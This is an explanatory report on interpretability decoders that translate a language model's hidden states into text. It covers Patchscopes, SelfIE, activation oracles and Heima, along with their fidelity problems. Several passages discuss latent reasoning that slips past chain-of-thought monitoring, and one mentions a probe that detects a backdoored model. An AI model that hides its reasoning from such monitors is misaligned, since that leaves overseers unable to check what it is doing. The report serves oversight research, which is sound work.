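# Decoders that translate a model's hidden states into natural language: how they work, what they cost and whether their text can be trusted

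## What a decoder for hidden states is, and what fidelity means

A decoder for hidden states is a language model that takes as input the hidden states of another language model, called the target model, and writes ordinary sentences about them. Hidden states are the target model's intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as rich in information but opaque to a human reader. Some papers call a decoder a verbalizer or an interpreter.

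Decoder designs vary. Heima, which compresses each written reasoning step into a single token, has a separate decoder for each step. A natural language autoencoder pairs its decoder with a second model that has to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. Whatever the design, a language model can produce a fluent sentence about almost anything, and a reader who cannot read the hidden state has no direct way to check the sentence.

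### From a sentence to an activation

Given the unfinished sentence "The river that flows through Vienna is the", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, there are eight. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the eight vectors through a series of layers, each of which modifies them. After the last layer, it uses the vector at the final position to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A competent model puts most of the probability on "Danube".

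Two components do the work inside a layer. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each position by itself. Neither component overwrites the vector; each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

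$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, because every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector in the residual stream at one token position after one layer, usually written $h_i^\ell$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$.

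A model with 32 layers would produce 256 activations for the eight tokens, and it matters a great deal which of them a decoder receives. In these models, attention draws only on the current token and those before it, so the activation at "river" holds nothing about Vienna, which comes later in the sentence. The activation at the final "the" may hold the city, the grammar of the phrase, the expectation of a river's name and, in a late enough layer, "Danube" itself. The same few thousand numbers encode all of this, and no single number stands for the city or the river. One explanation is that models store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, known as superposition, as a hypothesis with decent support but no proof.

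### A reader attached from outside

Decoders are post-hoc tools, which play no part in producing the target model's answer. With the decoder switched off, the target still completes the sentence with "Danube". Because a mistake in the decoder's text doesn't affect the target's output, good performance by the target is no evidence that the text is right.

Older tools also take an activation as input, but their output is much narrower. A linear probe is a simple classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that researchers fit on labelled examples. It returns a label from a list they chose beforehand, such as "mentions a European city" or "doesn't mention a European city". The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score its vocabulary, and returns a ranking of single tokens, perhaps with "Danube" near the top. A sparse autoencoder approximates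 the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its output is a list of active features, and a person or another model still has to work out what each feature means.

A decoder could return "The sentence concerns Austria, and the name of a river comes next" even if no one had thought to look for Austria. This flexibility makes decoders attractive, but it also allows more kinds of errors than a probe for European cities, which can be wrong only about those cities.

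### Reasoning that leaves no text

Much of the demand for decoders comes from a worry about where models do their reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass through its fixed stack of layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the usual remedy, in which the model writes down an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and continues from there. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, made models considerably more capable and gave developers something to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in monitoring it for signs of an intent to misbehave. They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile and that monitoring misses some misbehaviour even now.

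Latent reasoning does away with the notes. The intermediate steps stay in hidden states, and the model writes only the answer. In the variety that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines, the model takes the hidden state at its last position and, where it would normally pick a token, feeds the vector itself back in as the next input:

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

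Here $F_\theta$ is the transformer (the layered network described above), $E(x)$ is the prompt in vector form, $e_{1:t}$ are the vectors fed back so far, and $g$ either leaves the hidden state unchanged or applies a learned map. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing tokens. COCONUT, one such system, learns to do this in stages, as training gradually replaces written steps with hidden states. Another, CODI, learns by self-distillation, with the model's own written reasoning as the teacher.

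The main argument for reasoning in hidden states instead of text is that they can hold more information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token holds about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers holds 40,960, or roughly 2,700 times as many. This comparison doesn't show how much useful reasoning a model actually stores in a hidden state. The drawback is clearer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these vectors have no inherent reading as text, which makes this kind of reasoning efficient but also raises the safety concern.

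Hidden reasoning does not require a special design, because every model computes something between one token and the next. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) describes Astra as doing more of its thinking beyond human oversight.

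Accounts differ on how much more computation Astra does before it writes anything. Hashim relays an anonymously sourced press report that Astra uses recurrent depth (also called a looped transformer), which increases that computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. The longer trend looks less reassuring, because in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues found that models which predict text better before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. They expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent, though they call their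 measures imperfect proxies.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) lists translating hidden states back into text among the ways to monitor latent reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that the study of model internals is not mature enough to replace readable chains of thought and probably will not be soon. It also predicts that models with a lot of hidden reasoning will be harder to interpret than today's, since they are likely to follow several threads at once and use concepts that people do not have. Decoders would then work worst on the models where they are most needed, because an English sentence cannot fully convey a concept that has no English equivalent.

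### How people train a decoder

Most decoders start as a copy of the target model, which already processes vectors of the right kind. Three training techniques are common.

- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, in the form of a product of two thin matrices; for a matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 and a rank of 16, that means 81,920 new numbers instead of about 6.6 million.
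- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model inputs together with the outputs it should produce, and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model generate its own outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

LoRA governs which weights change, so it combines with either of the other two.

Supervised fine-tuning needs correct text to train on, but nobody has the correct text for an activation. One substitute is text about the prompt that produced the activation, since the prompt is known. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the decoder's text, so what the decoder learns depends on what the score measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward their decoder when a second model can rebuild the activation from its text, and they acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward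 explanations for being faithful.

### Three questions inside "fidelity"

The question of whether a decoder's text is faithful combines at least three questions, and a text can do well on one and badly on another.

**Does the text state what the activation encodes?** Suppose a decoder receives the activation at the final "the" and writes, "The sentence comes from a travel guide about Austria, and the name of a river comes next." The vector may well encode Austria and the coming river, but the decoder may have confabulated the travel guide, which sounds just as plausible. It therefore makes sense to judge such a text claim by claim, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses "faithfulness" only in that sense. Such errors are common enough that Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, cite incomplete and hallucinated descriptions as the reason decoders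 are hard to rely on in practice.

"Encodes" is ambiguous, however. Barez and colleagues discuss the problem this causes for probes. When only a complex probe can extract a property, the vector may contain the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from something else. A decoder is in effect a probe with billions of weights and broad general knowledge, so this doubt is stronger for decoders.

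**Does the information come from the target model?** Suppose the prompt mentions Vienna and a river, and the decoder writes "Danube". The target may have retrieved the river's name and stored it in the vector. Or the vector may hold little more than the words of the prompt, and the decoder may recover "Vienna" and "river" and add "Danube" from what it learned in its own training. Recovering the input from the vector is called text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. A decoder might find the answer in the target's activations, or it might find only Alice's name there and answer from what it learned about her in training.

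A decoder is meant to provide privileged information, which an observer can get by inspecting the target's internals but not by prompting it. A text that only describes the input has little value to someone who already has the input. Decoders often start as copies of the target, which makes the source of their text harder to identify. Barez and colleagues note that copies usually make better decoders than other models do, which may mean that a model has some advantage in interpreting its own states. But a fresh copy also has all of the target's knowledge about, for example, the Danube, so if it writes "Danube", the text alone doesn't show whether the word came from the target's hidden state or from the decoder's own knowledge.

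**Does the text describe what caused the output?** An activation can hold information that no later layer uses. For example, the decoder might leave out the travel guide and write only "The sentence concerns Austria, and the name of a river comes next." Probes might confirm both claims, and the target model might really have put Austria into the vector because it looks up the country of any city in its input. The text would then describe the vector's content correctly, even if no later layer used the country.

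Someone might take the text as an explanation of why the target answered "Danube", and conclude that the target first identified Austria and then Austria's great river. To test this, a researcher replaces the Austria component with Portugal wherever it occurs and changes nothing else. The target still answers "Danube". The researcher then restores Austria and replaces Vienna with Lisbon, and the answer changes to "Tagus". In this invented model, the city is linked directly to its river. The Austria component was present but didn't affect the answer, and the text left out Vienna, which did. Anyone who relied on the text to correct a wrong river would have edited the country instead of the city.

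Real experiments are seldom this clear, because models often hold the same information in several places. An unchanged answer after one edit therefore does not prove that the edited information was unused. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use the same distinction to criticize decoders whose training rewards reconstruction. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. They see the same problem in chains of thought, where people treat text that accompanies a process as a report on that process.

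How much a causal account matters depends on the task. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm does not need one. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%, but did not reveal how the backdoor worked. Investigating an incident is more demanding. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which factors in its context drove the decision. An accurate inventory of the activation is not enough to identify those factors.

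## How an activation is fed into a language model

A language model normally takes text as input, so a decoder needs a way to take in a vector. The usual solution is to put a placeholder token in the decoder's prompt and replace that token's vector with an activation from the target model while the decoder processes the prompt. Researchers call this replacement patching or injection. The decoder's remaining layers then process the activation as they would any other token's vector.

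Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a notation that covers most later designs. The target model $M$ processes a prompt $S$, and the researcher saves one of its activations, $h_i^\ell$. The decoder $M^*$ processes a second prompt $T$, which has the placeholder at position $i^*$. At layer $\ell^*$ of the decoder, the researcher sets

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

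The bar marks the decoder's own states, and the function $f$ may rescale the vector, transform it another way or leave it unchanged. If $\ell^*$ is 0, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, which is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. Otherwise it replaces one of the placeholder's later hidden states.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the target model holds at "Vienna" in "The river that flows through Vienna is the".

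1. The researcher runs the target model on the sentence and saves $h_6^{16}$, the activation at the sixth token after layer 16.
2. The decoder receives the prompt "X Please repeat the previous message", in which "X" is the placeholder, so $i^*$ is 1.
3. The saved vector replaces the embedding of "X", and the decoder runs through all its layers. The later positions draw on the vector through attention, and the last position yields probabilities for the first word of the answer.
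4. The decoder adds a word to the prompt and runs again, with the vector still in its slot, until the text is complete.

The decoder never receives the original sentence, so if it writes "Vienna", the word almost certainly came from the vector. The decoder may have added anything else it writes, because the layers after the injection can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge.

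### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The two methods that popularized this technique, both from early 2024, need no training. The decoder is usually an unmodified copy of the target model, so the prompt has to get it to describe the vector.

Patchscopes uses a different prompt for each kind of question. One prompt identifies the token that a vector points to. It repeats random tokens in the pattern "token → same token" and ends with the placeholder, so that the decoder continues the pattern. Another prompt extracts a fact with a phrase such as "The largest city in x", where the activation at "States" in a sentence about the United States replaces "x". A third lists a few names with short descriptions, so that the decoder describes whatever is in the placeholder.

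Patchscopes clearly beat a trained linear probe on six of 12 fact-extraction tasks with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. When the task was to name a company's CEO, Patchscopes was right 48% of the time and the probe 5%. The probe had little training data, since half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. The scoring also favoured Patchscopes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues injected each vector at every layer of the decoder in turn and counted the answer as correct if any of the resulting texts contained it within 20 tokens, while the probe had only one guess.

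A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick the right text out of dozens, so this score overstates how useful the method is. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3, which has 32 layers. On questions about countries' currencies, Patchscopes averaged 0.31 over 15 source layers when a correct answer in any of the 32 texts counted. With one source layer and one injection layer, it scored 0.09, although part of that drop may come from the layers they chose. The results were also unstable, with the average over six tasks rising from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel on separate processors.

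*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses one general prompt. The user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the decoder's reply is prefilled with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The same activation replaces all five placeholders at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and the decoder continues the reply. In a test on text-based games, the decoder chose the true description of an object's state over a false one 60–80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

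Chen and colleagues also noticed that the decoder tends to keep writing after it has run out of information. An activation might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it holds only "Mount Everest". They therefore score each word $t_j$ by how much the activation raises its probability, given the words already written:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_j) = P(t_j \mid T, t_{<j}, h_i^\ell) - P(t_j \mid T, t_{<j})$$

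Once the decoder has written "Mount Everest", "tourist" is about as likely without the activation as with it, so "tourist" scores low. But the measure doesn't catch every addition. If the activation holds only "Vienna" and the decoder writes "Danube" without first writing "Vienna", "Danube" scores high, because the decoder would be unlikely to have written it without the activation.

### Choosing the layers

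What a decoder can find in an activation depends on the layer the activation comes from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fed the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B and decoded the activation at its last token. The text decoded from the first two layers described a country in the United Kingdom. The text from layer 4 described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and only from layer 6 did the text describe Diana herself. Each text was a reasonable account of what the model had computed by that layer, but a user who decoded only layer 2 would have concluded that the model was representing Wales.

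Injecting at a late layer causes a different problem. The slot holds the placeholder's own vector until layer $\ell^*$, and by then later positions have already taken information from it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminates the text. A reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), a post that applied the technique to sparse autoencoder features, similarly found that some explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder was the letter "X". The explanations became more consistent when the reader shortened the prompt and replaced the "X" with the model's token for unknown text.

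### Making a middle-layer vector readable

Injecting at the embedding leaves no trace of the placeholder, but the decoder's first layer has only ever processed token embeddings. An activation from a middle layer differs from these in direction and length. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that vectors at the start of the residual stream point in quite different directions from later ones, while similarity from layer to layer is fairly stable after that. This fits the hypothesis Chen and colleagues used to justify SelfIE, that the layers may share one way of representing things because they all add to the same running sum. The finding would also help explain why injection at layer 3 worked without training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got nonsense from an untrained copy when they put the activation in the embedding slot.

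The simplest remedy is to use a fixed scale to change the vector's length. *Self-explaining SAE features* shows that this length strongly affects an untrained decoder's explanations. They contradicted one another when the vector was too short and became generic when it was too long, for example "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best length varied from feature to feature.

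Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one length for all activations. They first normalise each vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a constant $\alpha$. To find good values, they trained decoders at various scales, once with the correct texts and once with randomly assigned ones, and looked for the scale at which the correct texts helped most. From these trials they derived a rule of thumb, which is to set $\alpha$ near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer:

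$$\alpha \approx \text{Quantile}_{0.75}\big(\lVert h^\ell \rVert\big)$$

The injected vector is far longer than a typical embedding. The researchers conjecture that a long vector passes through the decoder's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can process activations of its kind. They haven't studied the mechanism carefully, but the arithmetic of the residual stream makes it plausible. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the amount it adds doesn't grow in proportion to the vector's length. If the early layers add a total of 10 units at right angles to the vector, a vector of length 10 turns by 45 degrees, while one of length 100 turns by about 6.

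**Injection after the early layers.** Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, avoid the embedding slot. Their activation oracles, which are decoders trained to answer questions about activations, receive the vector after the second layer. The vector $v$ is added to the placeholder's state $h$ at matching length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

An earlier attempt replaced the state outright, but the states at the placeholder positions grew up to 100,000-fold during training. Bauer and colleagues adopted the additive formula, which adds the activation to the existing state. They found that a stronger injection improved their overall score only slightly but raised their score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models normally spread their attention over many tokens, so a single token that carries the whole message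 has to stand out.

Researchers have not settled which approach is better. Bauer and colleagues report that replacing the embedding did worse in every run they tried on Qwen3-8B, though they made no formal comparison. But embedding replacement works in natural language autoencoders, and it worked in Karvonen and colleagues' own oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5.

**A learned affine map.** Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the decoder's weights frozen and train only the function $f$. Their smallest useful version is $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ a vector that is the same for every activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 trainable numbers. They trained it on pairs of vectors and known labels and measured how well the decoder predicted the labels of vectors it had not met before:

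| Function $f$ | Trainable numbers | Loss on new vectors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vector | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and constant vector | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| The same plus a rank-64 correction | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and constant vector | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The constant vector accounts for about 85% of the improvement. By itself it can't convey anything about a particular activation, so much of the gain may come from learning what labels generally look like. A second test gives better evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations' content. Pepper and colleagues took activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics and checked whether the decoder's description was closer to the right topic than to any other. The untrained method succeeded for about 1% of topics, the scale with a constant vector for 79%, and a full matrix for 94%.

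The full matrix did badly outside its training data. When Pepper and colleagues applied the version trained on Wikipedia topics to sparse autoencoder features, 22% of its descriptions led to text that activated the feature, compared with 39% for the simple map and 30% with no training. The topic vectors vary mostly within about 200 dimensions, whereas the features span nearly the whole space. A matrix fitted to the topics distorts the other dimensions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only a small benefit from an affine map in informal trials, but their decoder was also trained and could learn much of the adjustment without the map.

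**Fine-tuning the decoder** is the most thorough remedy because it changes the layers that have to process the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train their decoder to summarize the text behind each activation, and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers. Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning alters the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues keep the target model unchanged by switching off the decoder's LoRA weights whenever they collect activations, but the fine-tuned decoder is no longer identical to the target model.

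### One vector, many positions or several layers

Patchscopes, SelfIE and natural language autoencoders decode one activation at a time, so each text corresponds to a specific place in the target's computation. Activation oracles can take many activations at once, with one placeholder for each. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are the placeholders.

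Decoders usually do better when given activations from more positions. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was given the full text and asked the same question. Hallucinations also declined roughly in proportion to the number of activations.

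More activations are not always better. Karvonen and colleagues tested target models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The single activation at the start of the model's reply worked better than the whole sequence, perhaps because the other activations diluted the signal. More positions also make it easier to recover the text from the activations, and a decoder given the full sequence can answer many classification questions from that text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave single activations extra weight in part of their training.

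Feeding in activations from several layers gives the decoder information about how the state at one position changes with depth. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, 62% of the way through the model. Using layers 21 to 25 together gave better results but required five times as many slots, which slows training. The team concludes that a well-chosen single layer gives most of the benefit.

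### Decoders from another model family

The decoders described so far are copies of the target model or closely related to it. In principle, any language model could decode activations from any other, because the injection step only requires a vector of the right size and $f$ can change the size. Li and colleagues tested this with activations from Llama 3 and a decoder from the Ministral family, both with eight billion parameters. For Patchscopes, they learned an affine map between the two models' hidden states. For the trained method, they fine-tuned Ministral directly on Llama's activations.

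On country currencies, the trained method's accuracy fell from 0.79 with a Llama decoder to 0.00 with Ministral. The 0.79 is an average over 15 source layers, while the Ministral result uses only layer 15. The Llama decoder's accuracy at layer 15 alone is almost the same as its average. The table gives the results for layer 15.

| Task | Trained, Llama decoder | Trained, Ministral decoder | Patchscopes, Llama decoder | Patchscopes, Ministral decoder |
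|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Food and country | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Maker of a product | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The trained columns are more informative about the change of family than the Patchscopes columns, because Patchscopes already did poorly within one family. Ministral scored 0.85 on the currency questions when it received them as plain text, and 0.77 when Li and colleagues trained it on its own activations. It could have answered most of them if it had recovered just the country's name from Llama's vectors. The failure is therefore in transferring information from one family to the other.

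This test covered only one pair of models, in one direction, with one training recipe, so it doesn't prove that such transfer is impossible. Karvonen and colleagues cite two earlier projects whose decoders interpreted activations from other models, although one of them found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. A difference in size seems to be less of an obstacle than a difference in model family. Ghandeharioun and colleagues injected activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and generally got better descriptions than the smaller model gave of its own activations.

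A decoder can also be reused between versions of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on a base model's activations and applied them to fine-tuned variants without further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between these variants, though they did not study it closely. A developer can therefore probably keep one decoder through several rounds of fine-tuning, but should expect to train a new one for a model from another family.

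## Heima: one decoder for each compressed reasoning step

Heima uses a separate decoder for each step of a model's reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a model that answers questions about images and trained it to replace each written reasoning step with one special token, called a thinking token. They then trained each decoder to turn the hidden state at its step's token back into the text the token had replaced. A revised version followed in May 2026 and appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

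Heima's reasoning steps existed as text before they were compressed, so Shen and colleagues could compare each decoder's output with the original text. Ordinary activations have no original text to compare against. It is less clear whether Heima's original text describes anything the compressed model computes.

### Three written stages become three tokens

Heima starts from LLaVA-CoT, an 11-billion-parameter model that writes its reasoning in three stages before it answers. It learned this format from LLaVA-CoT-100k, a dataset of 100,000 questions about images. In each example, a summary restates the question, a caption describes the image, and a reasoning stage explains how the answer follows from both.

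Write $X_v$ for the image, $X_q$ for the question, $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ for the three written stages, and $Y$ for the answer. Heima adds three tokens to the model's vocabulary, $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$, one for each stage. In phase $s$ of the training, thinking tokens stand in for the first $s$ stages and the rest remain text. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this sequence as probable as possible over the $N$ training examples:

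$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_s,\; C^{(i)}_{s+1},\dots,C^{(i)}_3,\; Y^{(i)} \;\big|\; X_v^{(i)}, X_q^{(i)}\big)$$

| Phase | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|
| 0 | Summary, caption, reasoning, answer |
| 1 | Thinking token, caption, reasoning, answer |
| 2 | Two thinking tokens, reasoning, answer |
| 3 | Three thinking tokens, answer |
| Recovering | The same as phase 3, at a tenth of the learning rate |

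The gradual schedule lets the model adjust to losing one stage before it loses the next. The recovering phase is meant to help the three tokens work together. Shen and colleagues trained the model with LoRA at rank 16 throughout and kept its image encoder frozen. The finished model, which they call the Heima encoder, is the target model for the decoders.

The summary token $\tau_1$ has no index $i$ because it is the same for every image and question. The model soon learns to produce it every time, and after that, predicting the token no longer trains the model to encode anything about the image. Only the loss on later text can train the model to store useful information at that position, and in phase 3 the only later text is the answer. No term in the objective rewards a thinking token for preserving the stage it replaced. The answer's tokens can also attend directly to the image and the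 question, so the model could in principle bypass the thinking tokens.

### Much shorter output, weaker mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested Heima on six benchmarks of questions about images. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The first column shows results for the general-purpose Llama model that LLaVA-CoT was made from.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | LLaVA-CoT | Heima |
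|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 48.1 (140) | 54.0 (181) | 49.9 (13) |
| MMBench | 58.2 (65) | 70.7 (155) | 72.8 (13) |
| MMVet | 50.2 (106) | 49.8 (227) | 43.3 (76) |
| MathVista | 50.3 (240) | 50.9 (216) | 43.6 (14) |
| AI2D | 68.5 (75) | 77.6 (179) | 77.5 (13) |
| HallusionBench | 37.2 (91) | 63.8 (178) | 60.6 (17) |
| Average accuracy | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Heima loses about three points of accuracy on average and generates roughly an eighth as many tokens. It usually generates about 13, although three thinking tokens and a one-letter answer would account for only four. Tags seem to make up most of the difference. In the raw output in the paper's code repository, shawnricecake's *Heima*, each thinking token has an opening and a closing tag around it, as does the answer. If every tag counts as one token, the eight tags and three thinking tokens add up to 11, which leaves about two for the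 answer.

The losses vary by type of question. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 54.8 to 41.0 in geometry reasoning and from 60.8 to 45.2 in statistical reasoning. It fell by only about two points on textbook questions and by less than one on questions of numerical common sense. On MMStar, accuracy also fell on mathematics questions, from 60.8 to 48.0, but rose from 40.0 to 43.2 on fine-grained perception. One hidden state per stage seems to be a better replacement for a description of a picture than for a calculation with several intermediate results.

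The ablations, which removed or changed one part of the method at a time, give some support to the training schedule. Average accuracy fell to 56.3 when the researchers compressed all three stages at once and to 56.6 when they skipped the recovering phase. But the recovering phase repeats the objective of phase 3, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training.

Another ablation varied the number of thinking tokens per stage. With two to 32 tokens instead of one, average accuracy was between 56.2 and 57.1, below the 58.0 for a single token. Making the number proportional to the length of the original text did no better, and at a ratio of 70% the model generated more tokens on MMStar than LLaVA-CoT did. If a lack of room in the thinking tokens limited accuracy, more tokens should have helped. The model may be unable to use more than one token per stage, or its answers may depend very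 little on what the tokens hold.

One could separate these two by training the same model to answer the same questions immediately, with no thinking tokens, and comparing the results. The first version of the paper does not include this comparison. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute, a replication of Heima on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller vision-language model. The rebuilt Heima averaged 60.9 on the same six benchmarks, against 61.3 for a version trained to write out the three stages.

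The small loss in accuracy after compression is weak evidence that the reasoning survived in hidden states, because written reasoning in this format did not help the model in the first place. The original Qwen model did as well without it, scoring 62.9, and its responses averaged 12 tokens or fewer on three of the six benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the rigid three-stage structure.

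### Three decoders and no image

The decoders have to supply the stronger evidence. Each of the three is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model from the same family as the target, with its own fine-tuning. To decode the caption stage, for example:

1. The frozen Heima encoder processes the image and the question and produces its thinking tokens.
2. The researchers save $H_2$, the state after the last layer at the caption token.
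3. The caption decoder receives a prompt that contains the question and asks for an explanation of the thinking behind the caption token. The token serves as a placeholder, and $H_2$ replaces its embedding.
4. The decoder writes a caption.

During training, the decoder for stage $s$, with weights $\eta_s$, learns to reproduce the dataset's text for that stage:

$$\max_{\eta_s} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_{\eta_s}\big(C_s^{(i)} \;\big|\; X_e,\, X_q^{(i)},\, H_s^{(i)}\big)$$

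Here $X_e$ is the explanatory part of the prompt. Shen and colleagues included it because they thought a single vector was not enough to guide a language model towards the original text. The formula leaves out the image $X_v$. The three decoders have eight billion parameters each, in addition to the target model's 11 billion, but a developer can store the hidden states and decode them later.

The paper's main illustration is a photograph of a car. The user asks which brand it is and what visual cues or badges indicate that. Heima produces its three thinking tokens and answers that the image shows a black BMW M3 on a road. The decoders then write three texts:

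- **Summary.** The model will identify the brand by examining logos, colour schemes and design elements.
- **Caption.** The image shows a sleek, modern sports car with a black exterior. A logo on its side looks like "a cross with a circle".
- **Reasoning.** The badge on the front grille is the key to the brand. It is a BMW badge, which confirms that the car is a BMW.

The summary could have come from the question alone, but the other two texts include "black" and "BMW", which don't occur in the question. A text-only model could guess the colour, and perhaps the sports car, but it would seldom guess the right brand. The hidden state at the reasoning token therefore almost certainly held information about BMW.

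The decoded text doesn't show that the model identified the car by its badge. The reasoning token comes just before the answer, so its state may already have contained the brand. A decoder that recovers "BMW" from the state and "badges" from the question can write that a badge on the grille identified the car. It would write much the same text if the target model had recognised the car by its shape. The logo is on the side of the car in the caption but on the grille in the reasoning, so at least one decoder may have filled in a detail.

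The reasoning decoder never received the caption, although Shen and colleagues describe it as deducing the brand from the distinctive symbol in the caption. It is a separate model with a separate hidden state, and nothing in the procedure makes the three texts agree. In the repository's version of the example, the reasoning text also opens with a stock phrase that presents it as an illustration of "the thinking progress". This phrase makes the text look like a transcript regardless of what the decoder writes next.

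### How close the texts come to the originals

Shen and colleagues compared the decoded stages with the dataset's originals on 4,300 test examples. They used BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words; ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that occur in the same order in both texts; and BERTScore, which compares the words by meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated each pair from 1 to 5.

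| Stage | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 15.9 | 41.6 | 73.4 | 4.1 |
| Caption | 12.8 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 11.2 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 3.2 |

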